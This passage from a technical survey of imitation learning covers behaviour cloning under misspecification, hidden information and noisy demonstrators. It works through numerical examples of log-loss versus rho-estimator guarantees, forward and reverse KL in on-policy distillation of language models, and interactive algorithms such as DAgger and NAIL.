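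A lower log loss does not always mean a smaller gap. If the clone also sees its own previous action, its total log loss on the recordings falls from 3.25 to 0.325, because the driver's first action reveals the other nine. The bound falls to 2.8, but the clone still loses 1.8 points because it has to guess the first action and then repeats that guess for the rest of the approach. Memory helps if it contains real evidence about the hidden variable, such as other cars slowing down. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, therefore looks for policies that infer hidden variables from the history of a run without picking up misleading correlations.

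Hidden information can also be harmless. If a driver passes an obstacle on the left or right for reasons the camera cannot detect, and both sides are equally safe, the mutual information may be as high as $\ln2\approx0.69$ while the gap is zero. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* includes such a case.

### How the log loss magnifies an unavoidable error

With a small student there is a further problem, because log-loss training may not find the best policy that the student can represent. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, define the unavoidable error as

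$$\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}^2=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}\big)$$

and look for guarantees of the form

$$D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}\big)\le C\,\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}^2+\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2.$$

The statistical error $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2$ vanishes as the number of recordings grows. The method multiplies the unavoidable error by the approximation factor $C$. Since total variation is at most $D_H$, the imitation gap is at most of order $R(\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}+\varepsilon_{\text{stat}})$.

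A small example shows how $C$ can grow with the length of a run. Suppose a teacher model has one fixed answer of 1,000 tokens for every prompt, and one prompt in 1,000 is unusual. The class contains two students:

- Student A copies the teacher perfectly on ordinary prompts. On unusual ones it gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of only 0.01.
- Student B copies the teacher perfectly on unusual prompts. On ordinary ones it gives the teacher's first token a probability of only 0.05, and it makes no other mistakes.

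A reproduces the teacher's answer on 99.9% of prompts and B on about 5%. But A's expected log loss is $0.001\times1{,}000\times\ln100=4.6$, while B's is $0.999\times\ln20=3.0$. With unlimited data, log-loss training therefore selects B. If the answers were 100 tokens long, A's loss would be 0.46 and training would select A.

More data makes the wrong choice more likely here. With 100 recorded answers, there is a 90% chance that none involves an unusual prompt, and then A has the lower loss. The learner picks B 63% of the time with 1,000 recorded answers and 87% with 10,000.

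Rohatgi and colleagues prove an upper limit on this effect. Let $W$ be the largest ratio between the probability that the demonstrator gives an action and the probability that a policy in the class gives it ($W=100$ in the example). With probability at least $1-\delta$, the log-loss clone satisfies, up to constants,

$$D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}\big)\lesssim\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)+\log W\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{H\log W}{\delta}\,\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}^2.$$

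They also construct tasks on which the factor $H\log W$ remains no matter how much data the learner has. The factor $1/\delta$ arises because a single unusual recorded run can determine which policy the learner chooses. If $W$ is infinite, $C$ is also infinite in the worst case, because the learner rejects a good policy if the recordings contain even one action to which that policy gives probability zero.

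The effect on reward can be large. Suppose a run earns at most 1, $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}^2$ is 0.0001 and $H$ is 1,000. With constants and logarithms set to 1, the unavoidable error adds 0.01 to the bound on the gap if $C=1$ and 0.32 if $C=H$.

### A better estimator and its cost in computation

Log-loss training fails in the example because one run can add thousands to a policy's loss. The $\rho$-estimator, a method from statistics due to Baraud and Birgé, limits the influence of each run. Rohatgi and colleagues apply it to cloning by choosing

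$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau\Big(\frac{\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(o^i)}{\mathbb{P}^{\pi'}(o^i)}\Big),\qquad\tau(x)=\frac{1-\sqrt x}{1+\sqrt x}.$$

Here $o^i$ is the $i$-th recorded run. The environment's transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the learner does not need them. The method compares each candidate $\pi$ with the rival $\pi'$ that does best against it, and $\tau$ keeps each run's contribution between $-1$ and 1. With 10,000 recordings in the example, about ten unusual prompts count against student A by 1 each, while the 9,990 ordinary ones count in its favour by 0.63 each, so the method selects A.

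In general, the $\rho$-estimator achieves a constant $C$ and a statistical error of order $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. It uses only the recordings, without running the policy or querying the demonstrator. So a learner can, in principle, keep the unavoidable error from growing with $H$.

The $\rho$-estimator is hard to compute. Its ratio compares whole runs, so the sum does not split into separate losses for each token, and the learner has to search for the best rival to every candidate. This is feasible only for a short list of policies. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore suggest training several log-loss clones on separate parts of the data and using the $\rho$-estimator to choose among them, which removes the factor $1/\delta$ but leaves $H\log W$. If the learner also sees the teacher's probability for each recorded token, mixing a tiny share of the teacher's probabilities into the student's inside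 the logarithm replaces $\log W$ with $\log(Hn)$.

Changing the per-token loss cannot do much better. When every step has its own rule, any method that fits the steps one after another has a $C$ of at least order $H$ for some demonstrator, even if it knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. This includes Ross and Bagnell's forward training, so asking the demonstrator for more actions does not always help. However, the proof uses a case where the unavoidable error is only $2^{-H}$, so the theorem does not show a loss large enough to matter in practice.

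Other kinds of algorithm face a computational limit. Rohatgi and colleagues study models that choose each token by a softmax over weighted sums of fixed features. They show that if learning parities with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard, then no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a $C$ that grows like $e^{(\log H)^{1-c}}$ for any fixed $c>0$, which is slower than every power of $H$. This does not rule out a factor such as $\sqrt H$. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they reduce $C$ to order $H/K$ by learning blocks of $K$ tokens at a time. This takes polynomial time for a fixed $K$, but the running time rises steeply as $K$ increases.

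Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, attribute the factor of $H$ to the use of Hellinger distance. They measure both the unavoidable error and the final one by the KL divergence from the demonstrator's runs to the clone's, which is what log-loss training minimises. $C$ can then be as close to 1 as desired for any $H$. The dependence on $H$ moves to the statistical error, which is of order $H\log|\Pi|/n$ if the log probability ratios are bounded. They prove that this dependence is unavoidable even when all steps share one rule, but prefer to have it there because more data reduces the statistical error.

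This solves the problem only if the best KL divergence is small. In the two-student example, student B has the lowest divergence, 3.0, so a learner that picks B fully satisfies the KL guarantee but still gives the wrong answer 95% of the time. A KL divergence limits the imitation gap to $R\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which guarantees nothing once the divergence reaches 2.

### Finding out which mistakes are costly

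A learner that has to make some mistakes should avoid the serious ones, but the recordings do not show which those are. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, argue that the learner must interact with the environment to find out. For example, a humanoid robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but unable to get there. A robot arm may bring a peg close to a hole but lack the sense of touch needed to insert it. Practising the demonstrator's moves is of little use if the robot cannot reach the states where the demonstrator made them, or cannot continue as the demonstrator did.

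Their method, GUITAR, uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. It repeats two steps:

1. Update the reward function towards one that gives the demonstrator a higher total than the learner's policies so far.
2. Improve the policy for that reward by trial and error, starting practice runs from recorded states instead of the beginning of the task.

Starting from recorded states saves the learner from having to explore the whole environment. How well this works depends on how much the policy class can improve in those states. Let $A_r^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the advantage of action $a$ over policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$. The completeness error is

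$$\varepsilon_\Pi=\max_{\pi,r}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_E}\big[\max_aA_r^{\pi}(s,a)\big]-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_E,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_r^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\Big\}.$$

It compares the best improvement by any action with the best improvement that a policy in the class can make. With unlimited demonstrations and rewards between 0 and 1 per step,

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\le H\varepsilon_\Pi+H^2\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{N}},$$

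where $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the error of the trial-and-error step, $\mathcal R$ is the set of reward functions and $N$ is the number of rounds. More practice reduces the last two terms, leaving $H\varepsilon_\Pi$. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues conclude that errors do not compound quadratically if $\varepsilon_\Pi$ stays constant as tasks get longer. But the condition has to be stricter for the bound to be useful. A value of 0.05 limits the gap to 5 points on a hundred-step task, while a value of 1 allows the loss of the entire reward.

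Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a result by Jia and colleagues for tasks with no special structure. In the worst case, a learner needs a number of queries proportional to $|\Pi|$, which can be as large as $2^H$, even if the demonstrator reveals the value of any action the learner asks about. A learner that knows the dynamics can avoid these queries by comparing every pair of policies with the demonstrations, but this is impossible for neural networks.

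The learner may also do better to practise from recorded states other than the demonstrator's. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that this can reduce the data needed, provided those states cover the ones that the best policy in the class would visit. Clumsy runs by a robot of the same build may therefore provide more useful starting states than a skilled person's demonstrations. The paper's experiments on simulated control and locomotion tasks supported this.

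DAgger instead queries the demonstrator, and its bound of $\mu H(\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N)$ already allows for misspecification, because $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best policy in the class. At the crossing, the best rule for the camera is always to keep driving, so $\varepsilon_N=0.1$ and $\mu=1$. As the regret $\gamma_N$ vanishes, the bound approaches 1 point, compared with the 1.8 points that the log-loss clone loses. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) extended such guarantees to general policy classes with discrete actions, where earlier results needed convex losses or special classes. Its algorithm requires a routine that finds the best classifier for any dataset, and access to samples from a distribution that covers every state a policy in the class might reach. But DAgger counts disagreements without weighting them by the points they lose, so a learner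 that minimised its disagreements would keep driving even if failing to brake for the pedestrian lost 1,000 points.

### On-policy distillation and its two objectives

For language models, learning from a teacher's feedback on the student's own answers is called on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reports how likely it would have been to write each token. Training then makes the student's token probabilities more like the teacher's. It usually minimises the reverse KL divergence, while ordinary cloning minimises the forward one:

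$$\text{forward: }\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}\|\mathbb{P}^{\pi}\big),\qquad\text{reverse: }\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi}\|\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}\big).$$

Forward KL averages over the teacher's answers and is large if the student rarely writes something the teacher often writes. Reverse KL averages over the student's answers and is large if the student writes things the teacher almost never would. If the class contains the teacher, both reach zero at the same policy. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) explain in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* that reverse KL is appealing for a limited student because it lets the student concentrate on the part of the teacher's behaviour that it can represent.

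Suppose a teacher gives probability 0.495 to each of two correct answers and 0.005 to each of two wrong ones, and the class contains only the two students in the table.

| Student | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | Success rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread out | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Concentrated | 0.97 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 98% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

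Minimising forward KL selects the student that is right half the time, while minimising reverse KL selects the one that is almost as accurate as the teacher, which is right 99% of the time. The table is based on full knowledge of the teacher, so reverse KL's advantage comes from the objective and not from the source of the answers.

### When distillation benefits from interaction

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested whether on-policy distillation still helps when the student can represent the teacher. They used reinforcement learning to train language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles or mathematics problems. Each trained model was then the teacher for a fresh copy of its starting model, so the student could represent the teacher. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, which is behaviour cloning,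 matched the teacher on all the tasks. On-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster to train than behaviour cloning.

Fine-tuning did much worse with outside teachers. Zhang and colleagues used ready-made solutions for the puzzles, and for grade-school mathematics they used answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that gets over 95% of those problems right. The students fell well short of these teachers. They also generalised worse to new kinds of puzzle, and on the mathematics they lost more of their earlier abilities. This supports the view that misspecification matters more than compounding error, but the comparison changes several things at once. For example, a teacher made from the student's own starting model is close to the student in style, which may make it easier to copy. Zhang and colleagues did not test on-policy distillation with the outside teachers,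 so the evidence that it helps in such cases comes from other work.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that cloning from recordings can fail when the task is a single decision, so $H=1$ and no error can compound. In their construction, each prompt has three possible answers. The first is always correct, but the student cannot give it. Of the other two, one is correct, and a separate coin toss for each prompt decides which. The teacher gives the first answer with probability $1-1/C$ and the other correct answer with probability $1/C$. Here $C$ is the coverage coefficient of the best student relative to the teacher. Both the teacher and the best student score 1, so the shortfall below is both an imitation gap and an optimality gap. For every method that learns from $n$ recorded answers, some version of the task has

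$$1-\mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)]\gtrsim\min\Big\{1,\frac{C\log|\Pi|}{n}\Big\}.$$

Suppose there are 20 rare prompts, each with probability 0.01, and $C=100$. Each rare prompt appears about 100 times among 10,000 recordings, but for each one there is a 37% chance that the recordings contain no answer the student can use. The student then has to guess, which makes its average loss over all prompts 0.037. If it could instead try one of its two answers and ask how likely the teacher was to give it, one try per prompt would be enough to find the right one.

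The $\rho$-estimator would not help in this task. With $C=100$, the squared Hellinger distance between student and teacher at a prompt is 1.8 if the student chooses correctly and 2 if it chooses wrongly. A guarantee that allows a constant multiple of the smallest distance cannot distinguish a correct choice from a wrong one. The result would change if the recordings listed the teacher's probability for every possible answer, because one recording of each prompt would then be enough.

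Distance from the teacher can also be a poor guide to reward in practice. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has almost 700 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its answers. Each model generated 840 answers to problems from the AIME mathematics competitions. The shares of answers containing "wait" differed by 29 percentage points, and the total variation distance between the distributions of answer lengths was 29.99%. The total variation distance between the full answer distributions was therefore at least about 30%, so a bound based on it allows a performance gap of at least about 30 points. The actual gap was 5.46 points.

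What matters for reward is which of the teacher's preferences the student can adopt. Zhang and colleagues express this by splitting the teacher's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ into three parts:

$$\log\pi_E(y\mid x)=\alpha\,r(x,y)+g(x,y)+b(x).$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $\alpha>0$ is its weight in the score, $g$ collects the teacher's other preferences, and $b$ does not depend on the answer. Let $\pi_\Pi$ be the best student in the class, and suppose training finds a student whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible. The alignment condition is that such a student can exceed $\pi_\Pi$ in its average $g$ by at most $\delta$. Since its total score is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of $\pi_\Pi$, it follows that

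$$J(\pi_\Pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{\varepsilon+\delta}{\alpha}.$$

This compares the student with the best student in its class rather than with the teacher. For example, if a teacher favours short answers but every student that solves the problems needs long ones, the teacher's bias hardly affects which student scores highest.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the condition with policies that draw a point in the plane from a normal distribution. A point earns 1 if its second coordinate is not negative. The teacher's distribution is centred at $(-2,2)$. In one class of students, the first coordinate of the centre must be 0 but the second is free. The closest student to the teacher is centred at $(0,2)$ and earns 0.977 on average. In another class, the two coordinates must be equal. The closest student is then centred at $(0,0)$ and earns only 0.5 on average, although students further up the diagonal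 earn almost 1. Forward and reverse KL give the same result because all the distributions have the same spread, so the example shows when imitating a teacher brings reward, but not why interaction would do better than cloning.

Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of teacher made a clear difference when they used on-policy distillation to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter student with two 7-billion-parameter teachers. The student's average score on the AIME problems rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and to 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their estimate of the bound above was smaller for the better teacher at every $\varepsilon$ they checked. They calculated it from the rewards of student checkpoints from the same training runs, so it could explain the result only after training.

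### What the teacher has to reveal

Since reverse KL averages over the student's answers, it may seem to require training on them. Liu and colleagues show that it does not. They prove guarantees of the form

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}\|\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}\big)\lesssim B\Big[\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi}\|\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}\big)+\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}\Big],$$

where $B$ limits how unevenly a student's divergence from the teacher is spread over its own runs. If the teacher reveals its probabilities for every possible next token, the learner can reach this bound from either the student's answers or the teacher's, and no method can improve on the order of either term without making the other worse. $B$ may itself grow with the length of the answers.

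If the teacher reveals only the probability of the token the student wrote, learning from the student's answers can take far more data than learning from recordings of the teacher. Suppose no student gives any run more than $e^{B_\infty}$ times the probability the teacher gives it. Learning from recordings still achieves the bound above, with $B_\infty$ in place of $B$. With the student's own answers, the statistical error is larger in the worst case by a factor of about the smallest of $|\Pi|$, $e^{B_\infty}$ and the number of possible tokens. For example, if a teacher strongly prefers one token out of 1,000, a single recorded answer shows which one, while a student that sees only the probabilities of its own guesses needs about 500 guesses on average.

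Liu and colleagues' guarantee allows the final divergence to be a multiple of the smallest one in the class, so it does not contradict the single-decision task, where recordings were much less informative than questions. In that task with $C=100$, even the best student has a reverse KL of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, so the guarantee does not ensure that the learner finds that student.

Liu and colleagues also prove that common on-policy objectives can fail. These objectives score each candidate policy on answers that earlier students wrote, including ones the candidate would never write. In the paper's example, which has two decisions and two policies, the good policy handles one state badly but almost never reaches it. The bad policy often visits that state, so the good policy scores worse on the bad policy's runs. If training starts with the bad policy, it may never switch to the good one.

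To fix this, the learner gives each loss less weight if the candidate would have been less likely than the earlier student to reach that point, and it caps the total loss from any one run at 1. A similar cap improves learning from the teacher's answers, where the uncapped loss can multiply the unavoidable divergence by about $B^2$ instead of $B$. The on-policy algorithm keeps a separate weight for every policy in the class, so it is not yet practical for neural networks.

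### Several teachers at once

A single student cannot match several teachers that disagree, even if it can represent each of them. In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) work out what it learns instead. If teacher $i$ has policy $p_i$ and weight $w_i$ for a given prompt, the best compromises are

$$\text{forward KL: }\ \pi(y)=\sum_iw_i\,p_i(y),\qquad\text{reverse KL: }\ \pi(y)\propto\prod_ip_i(y)^{w_i}.$$

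The forward compromise is an ordinary average, equal to the clone's policy under hidden information when the hidden variable is the teacher's identity. The reverse compromise is a geometric average. Di and colleagues give algorithms that learn the forward compromise from the teachers' answers and the reverse one from feedback on the student's answers. In both cases, the average divergence from the target falls roughly as $\log T/T$ over $T$ rounds. The constants grow exponentially with answer length because the algorithms treat every possible beginning of an answer as a separate state.

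Suppose a prompt has ten possible answers, one of them correct, and a student learns from two teachers. The expert, with weight 0.9, gives the correct answer with probability 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong answers. The other, with weight 0.1, gives all ten answers equal probability. The student is then right 90% of the time under forward KL and 98% under reverse KL. Forgetting works similarly if the student's starting model is treated as one of the teachers, and Di and colleagues suggest that this may be why on-policy distillation tends to preserve earlier abilities better than fine-tuning.

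A confidently wrong teacher has the opposite effect. If the other teacher gives the correct answer a probability of $10^{-20}$, the success rate stays at 89% under forward KL but falls to 38% under reverse KL. Such extreme ratios can easily arise between long answers. If a teacher favours the wrong token by a factor of 1.6 at each of 100 steps, the whole wrong answer is about $10^{20}$ times as likely as the right one.

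Longer answers can also move the reverse compromise away from the expert when the other teacher is merely uninformative. In another example from Di and colleagues, every answer is a string made from two symbols, and the expert starts with the correct symbol 99% of the time. If it starts correctly, it chooses one of the symbols with probability 0.99 at each later step; otherwise, it chooses either symbol with equal probability. The other teacher has weight 0.1 and always chooses at random. The table gives the probability that the student starts correctly.

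| Length of answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.11 |

The geometric average raises the share of unlikely answers, and far more of these have a wrong start than a correct one. From 68 symbols on, answers with a wrong start have a higher combined probability than those with a correct start, although the expert's favourite answer is still the single most likely one.

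## When the demonstrator makes mistakes, 2024 to 2026

With unlimited data, a clone trained with log loss makes mistakes as often as its demonstrator. At the ten junctions, it therefore only matched the driver who gives way 90% of the time. The clone that always took the driver's most common action avoided those mistakes and earned every point.

### Beating every demonstrator

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when the second kind of clone can outperform all its demonstrators. In their model, $k$ demonstrators label the same inputs equally often, every input is a separate decision, and the learner has unlimited data and can represent any policy. The log-loss clone is then the plain average of the demonstrators' policies. Expected reward is linear in the action probabilities, so the clone's expected reward is the average of the demonstrators' and cannot exceed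 that of the best demonstrator.

Lowering the temperature changes this. In its usual form, sampling at temperature $\tau$ makes each action's probability proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the probability the clone learned. At $\tau=0.25$, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02, and as $\tau$ approaches zero only the most likely action remains. Zhang and colleagues prove that the clone beats every demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures exactly when the policy that always takes the most likely action beats them. They give two cases where it does:

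- A single demonstrator acts optimally with probability $1-\rho$ and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. However large $\rho$ is, short of 1, an optimal action is more likely than any other.
- Each of several demonstrators is perfect on its own part of the inputs and acts at random elsewhere, and the test inputs come from at least two of these parts.

Suppose there are five such specialists, ten possible actions and one right action for each input. If the test inputs are spread evenly over the five specialities, each demonstrator is right $0.2+0.8\times0.1=28\%$ of the time. On every input, the averaged policy assigns probability 0.28 to the right action and 0.08 to each wrong one. Sampling from this policy is also right 28% of the time. Taking its most likely action is always right, so the optimality gap disappears.

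The vote works because the wrong answers are scattered. If most demonstrators share a mistake, a low temperature makes the clone worse, as with the driver who gives way at only 40% of junctions.

Zhang and colleagues trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on the text of human games from the chess site Lichess. The text included moves and results but no board, rules or player ratings. Each model learned only from players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with cutoffs of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but the model with a cutoff of 1500 did not exceed it.

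The gain came from a few positions. For the model with the 1000 cutoff, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of its moves that Stockfish rated best rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. The model was still far from optimal, and its estimated chance of beating the weakest Stockfish level stayed below one half.

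Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, moves became less varied as the cutoff rose. That fits the explanation, but variety alone doesn't show that the errors cancel, and most middle-game positions occur too rarely to measure.

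### Demonstrators who know different things

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the voting effect with facts about fictional people and places. Each simulated demonstrator knew a random share of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs written by 100 demonstrators who each knew 20% of the facts. The model completed over 80% of the facts correctly at temperature zero, but its accuracy stayed close to 20% at temperature 1.

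People's misconceptions are often shared, so Abreu and colleagues also studied a case that does not rely on errors cancelling. If demonstrators write mostly about what they know, the data already favour the better source on each topic. Let $r_a(x)$ and $r_b(x)$ be the expected rewards of two demonstrators on input $x$, and $g_a(x)$ and $g_b(x)$ their shares of the data about it. For the clone to beat both, it must be true that

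$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0.$$

This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because half the left-hand side is the clone's lead over the two demonstrators' average, not over the better one. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 20% in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. On an even mixture of questions, each scores 55%. A clone that samples at temperature 1 scores $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.2=83\%$. The earlier theorem ruled out such a gain by assuming that every demonstrator contributes equally to every input.

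A third route is generalisation. If one demonstrator knows which town a person was born in and another knows which country that town is in, a learner may combine the two facts to name the person's country of birth, which neither demonstrator could do.

### A good policy hidden behind noise

These results treat each input as a separate decision. In a long task, a mistake also changes what the rest of the recording shows. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues analyse this effect in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. They assume that the demonstrator mixes a clean policy $\pi_c$ with a noise policy $\nu$:

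$$\pi_{E,h}(a\mid s)=(1-\eta)\,\pi_{c,h}(a\mid s)+\eta\,\nu_h(a\mid s).$$

The policy class contains the clean policy, and at first the learner also knows $\eta$ and $\nu$. It has to match the clean policy, so the quantity to bound is

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi_c)-J(\pi_E)\big]+\big[J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The second bracket is the imitation gap. If the clean policy is optimal, the whole expression is the optimality gap. A learner that knows the noise can allow for it by choosing the policy whose noisy version best explains the recordings:

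$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}-\log\Big((1-\eta)\,\pi_h(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)+\eta\,\nu_h(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)\Big).$$

By the clean-data theorem of Foster and colleagues, the noisy version of $\hat\pi$ then comes close to the demonstrator in Hellinger distance. But a small distance between the noisy policies can hide a much larger one between the clean policies. When the policies in the class are deterministic, Sriraman and colleagues prove that, up to constants,

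$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim R\,(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The exponent comes mainly from how few runs are free of noise. A run of $H$ steps contains no noise with probability $(1-\eta)^H$. With $\eta=0.05$ and $H=100$, that is 0.0059, or one run in 169. The proof works backwards from the last step and shows that noise can shrink the contribution of later differences between two policies by a factor of $1-\eta$ per step. The other two factors of $1-\eta$ arise because noise also obscures the action at the step where the policies differ. With all 102 factors, the multiplier is $0.95^{-102}\approx187$, so a guarantee that requires 10,000 clean runs requires about 1.9 million noisy ones. The table gives this multiplier for other cases.

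| Noise per step $\eta$ | $H=100$ | $H=200$ | $H=1{,}000$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 24,000 |
| 0.05 | 187 | 32,000 | $2\times10^{22}$ |

The noise does little harm while $\eta$ is well below $1/H$. Above that, no method that uses only recordings can avoid exponential growth on the hardest tasks. In one such task, only one action at each step leads onwards, and the others lead to a dead end. Two candidate policies agree until the last step, where one plays $a_1$ and the other $a_2$. Noise before the last step always leads to the dead end, and noise at the last step picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ with equal probability. One run of the clean policy would show which candidate is right. With 5% noise and 100 steps, only one run in 160 reaches the last step, so it takes about 480 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that step at least once.

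The task is extreme in two ways. First, the policies differ only at the end, so the error-free early steps of the recordings can't be used to tell them apart. If the same rule applied at every step, the early steps of every recording would provide evidence about it. Second, the demonstrator can't recover from a wrong action, so the steps after it are uninformative.

### Asking a noisy demonstrator

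An interactive learner can do much better on the same task. It takes the first 99 actions itself, without noise, so it reaches the last step every time and can ask the demonstrator what to do there. Noise makes each answer wrong with probability 0.025, but the majority of three answers is wrong with probability 0.002.

Sriraman and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning):

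1. Give every policy in the class equal weight.
2. In each round, run the weighted mixture of policies.
3. Ask the demonstrator for an action in every state of that run, without carrying the answers out.
4. Multiply each policy's weight by $\big(\prod_h\pi_{\eta,h}(a'_h\mid s_h)\big)^{1/H}$, where $a'_h$ is the answer at step $h$ and $\pi_\eta$ is that policy with the noise mixed in. Then rescale the weights to sum to one.
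5. After $n$ rounds, return the mixture from a randomly chosen round.

For any clean policy and any known noise, the result satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_H^2(\mathbb{P}^{\pi_c},\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi})\big]\lesssim\frac{H}{1-\eta}\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}.$$

If the clean policy is deterministic, the learned policy falls short of it by at most $R$ times this distance. The number of rounds needed grows with $H^2$ instead of exponentially, and any interactive method needs at least order $H$ rounds in this general setting.

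NAIL's polynomial bound can be larger than the corresponding bound for recordings. With a million policies, $\eta=0.05$, a target distance of 0.1 and constants set to 1, the bound for recordings requires 4.9 million 100-step runs and NAIL's requires 15 million. For 200-step runs, the figures are 830 million and 61 million.

The dependence on $H$ can disappear if the noise does not swamp rare choices. The condition is that, for some constant $\kappa$,

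$$\nu_h(a\mid s)\le\kappa\,\big(\pi_{c,h}(a\mid s)+\pi_h(a\mid s)\big)$$

for every action that either the clean policy or a candidate $\pi$ might take. Deterministic policies always satisfy it with $\kappa=1$. To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose the clean policy never takes some action, a candidate takes it with probability 0.01, and the noise takes it half the time. At $\eta=0.05$, mixing in the noise makes the squared Hellinger distance between the two about 13 times smaller. If the candidate's probability is 0.001, the distance becomes 110 times smaller. No fixed multiplier covers every case.

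Under this condition, the distance between the clean policy and the clone is at most of order $(1+\eta\kappa)/(1-\eta)^2$ times the distance between the demonstrator's answers and the noisy clone's answers on the clone's own runs. Sriraman and colleagues use this to give an algorithm that tests and eliminates candidates, with a bound that does not depend on $H$. But the algorithm needs data in proportion to $|\Pi|$ instead of $\log|\Pi|$, which is impractical for a large class. They left open whether one algorithm can avoid both the dependence on $H$ and the linear growth in $|\Pi|$ when the clean policy is random.

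### When the noise is unknown

A learner that does not know $\eta$ or $\nu$ may be unable to distinguish the clean policy from the noise. Sriraman and colleagues therefore add three assumptions: the clean policy is deterministic, the noise gives no action a probability above $\rho$, and $\eta$ is at most some $\alpha$ with $\alpha(1+\rho)<1$. The demonstrator then takes the right action with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and any particular wrong one with probability at most $\alpha\rho$. Because $\alpha\rho<1-\alpha$, the right action is the most likely one in every state, which is also what let the chess models improve on their players.

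The algorithm for this case, NAILGUN, runs the most likely action of its current mixture, so random choices by the learner do not spoil the run. It achieves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_H^2(\mathbb{P}^{\pi_c},\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi})\big]\lesssim\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\big(1-\alpha(1+\rho)\big)^2\,n},$$

with no factor of $H$. For $\alpha=0.05$ and $\rho=0.1$, the noise raises the data requirement by only 12%. Even at $\alpha=0.8$, it raises it by a factor of 69. With a million policies, a target distance of 0.1 and constants set to 1, the bound at 5% noise asks for about 155 rounds of questions. Learning from recordings of 100-step runs takes about 26,000 by the earlier bound, even though that learner knows the noise exactly.

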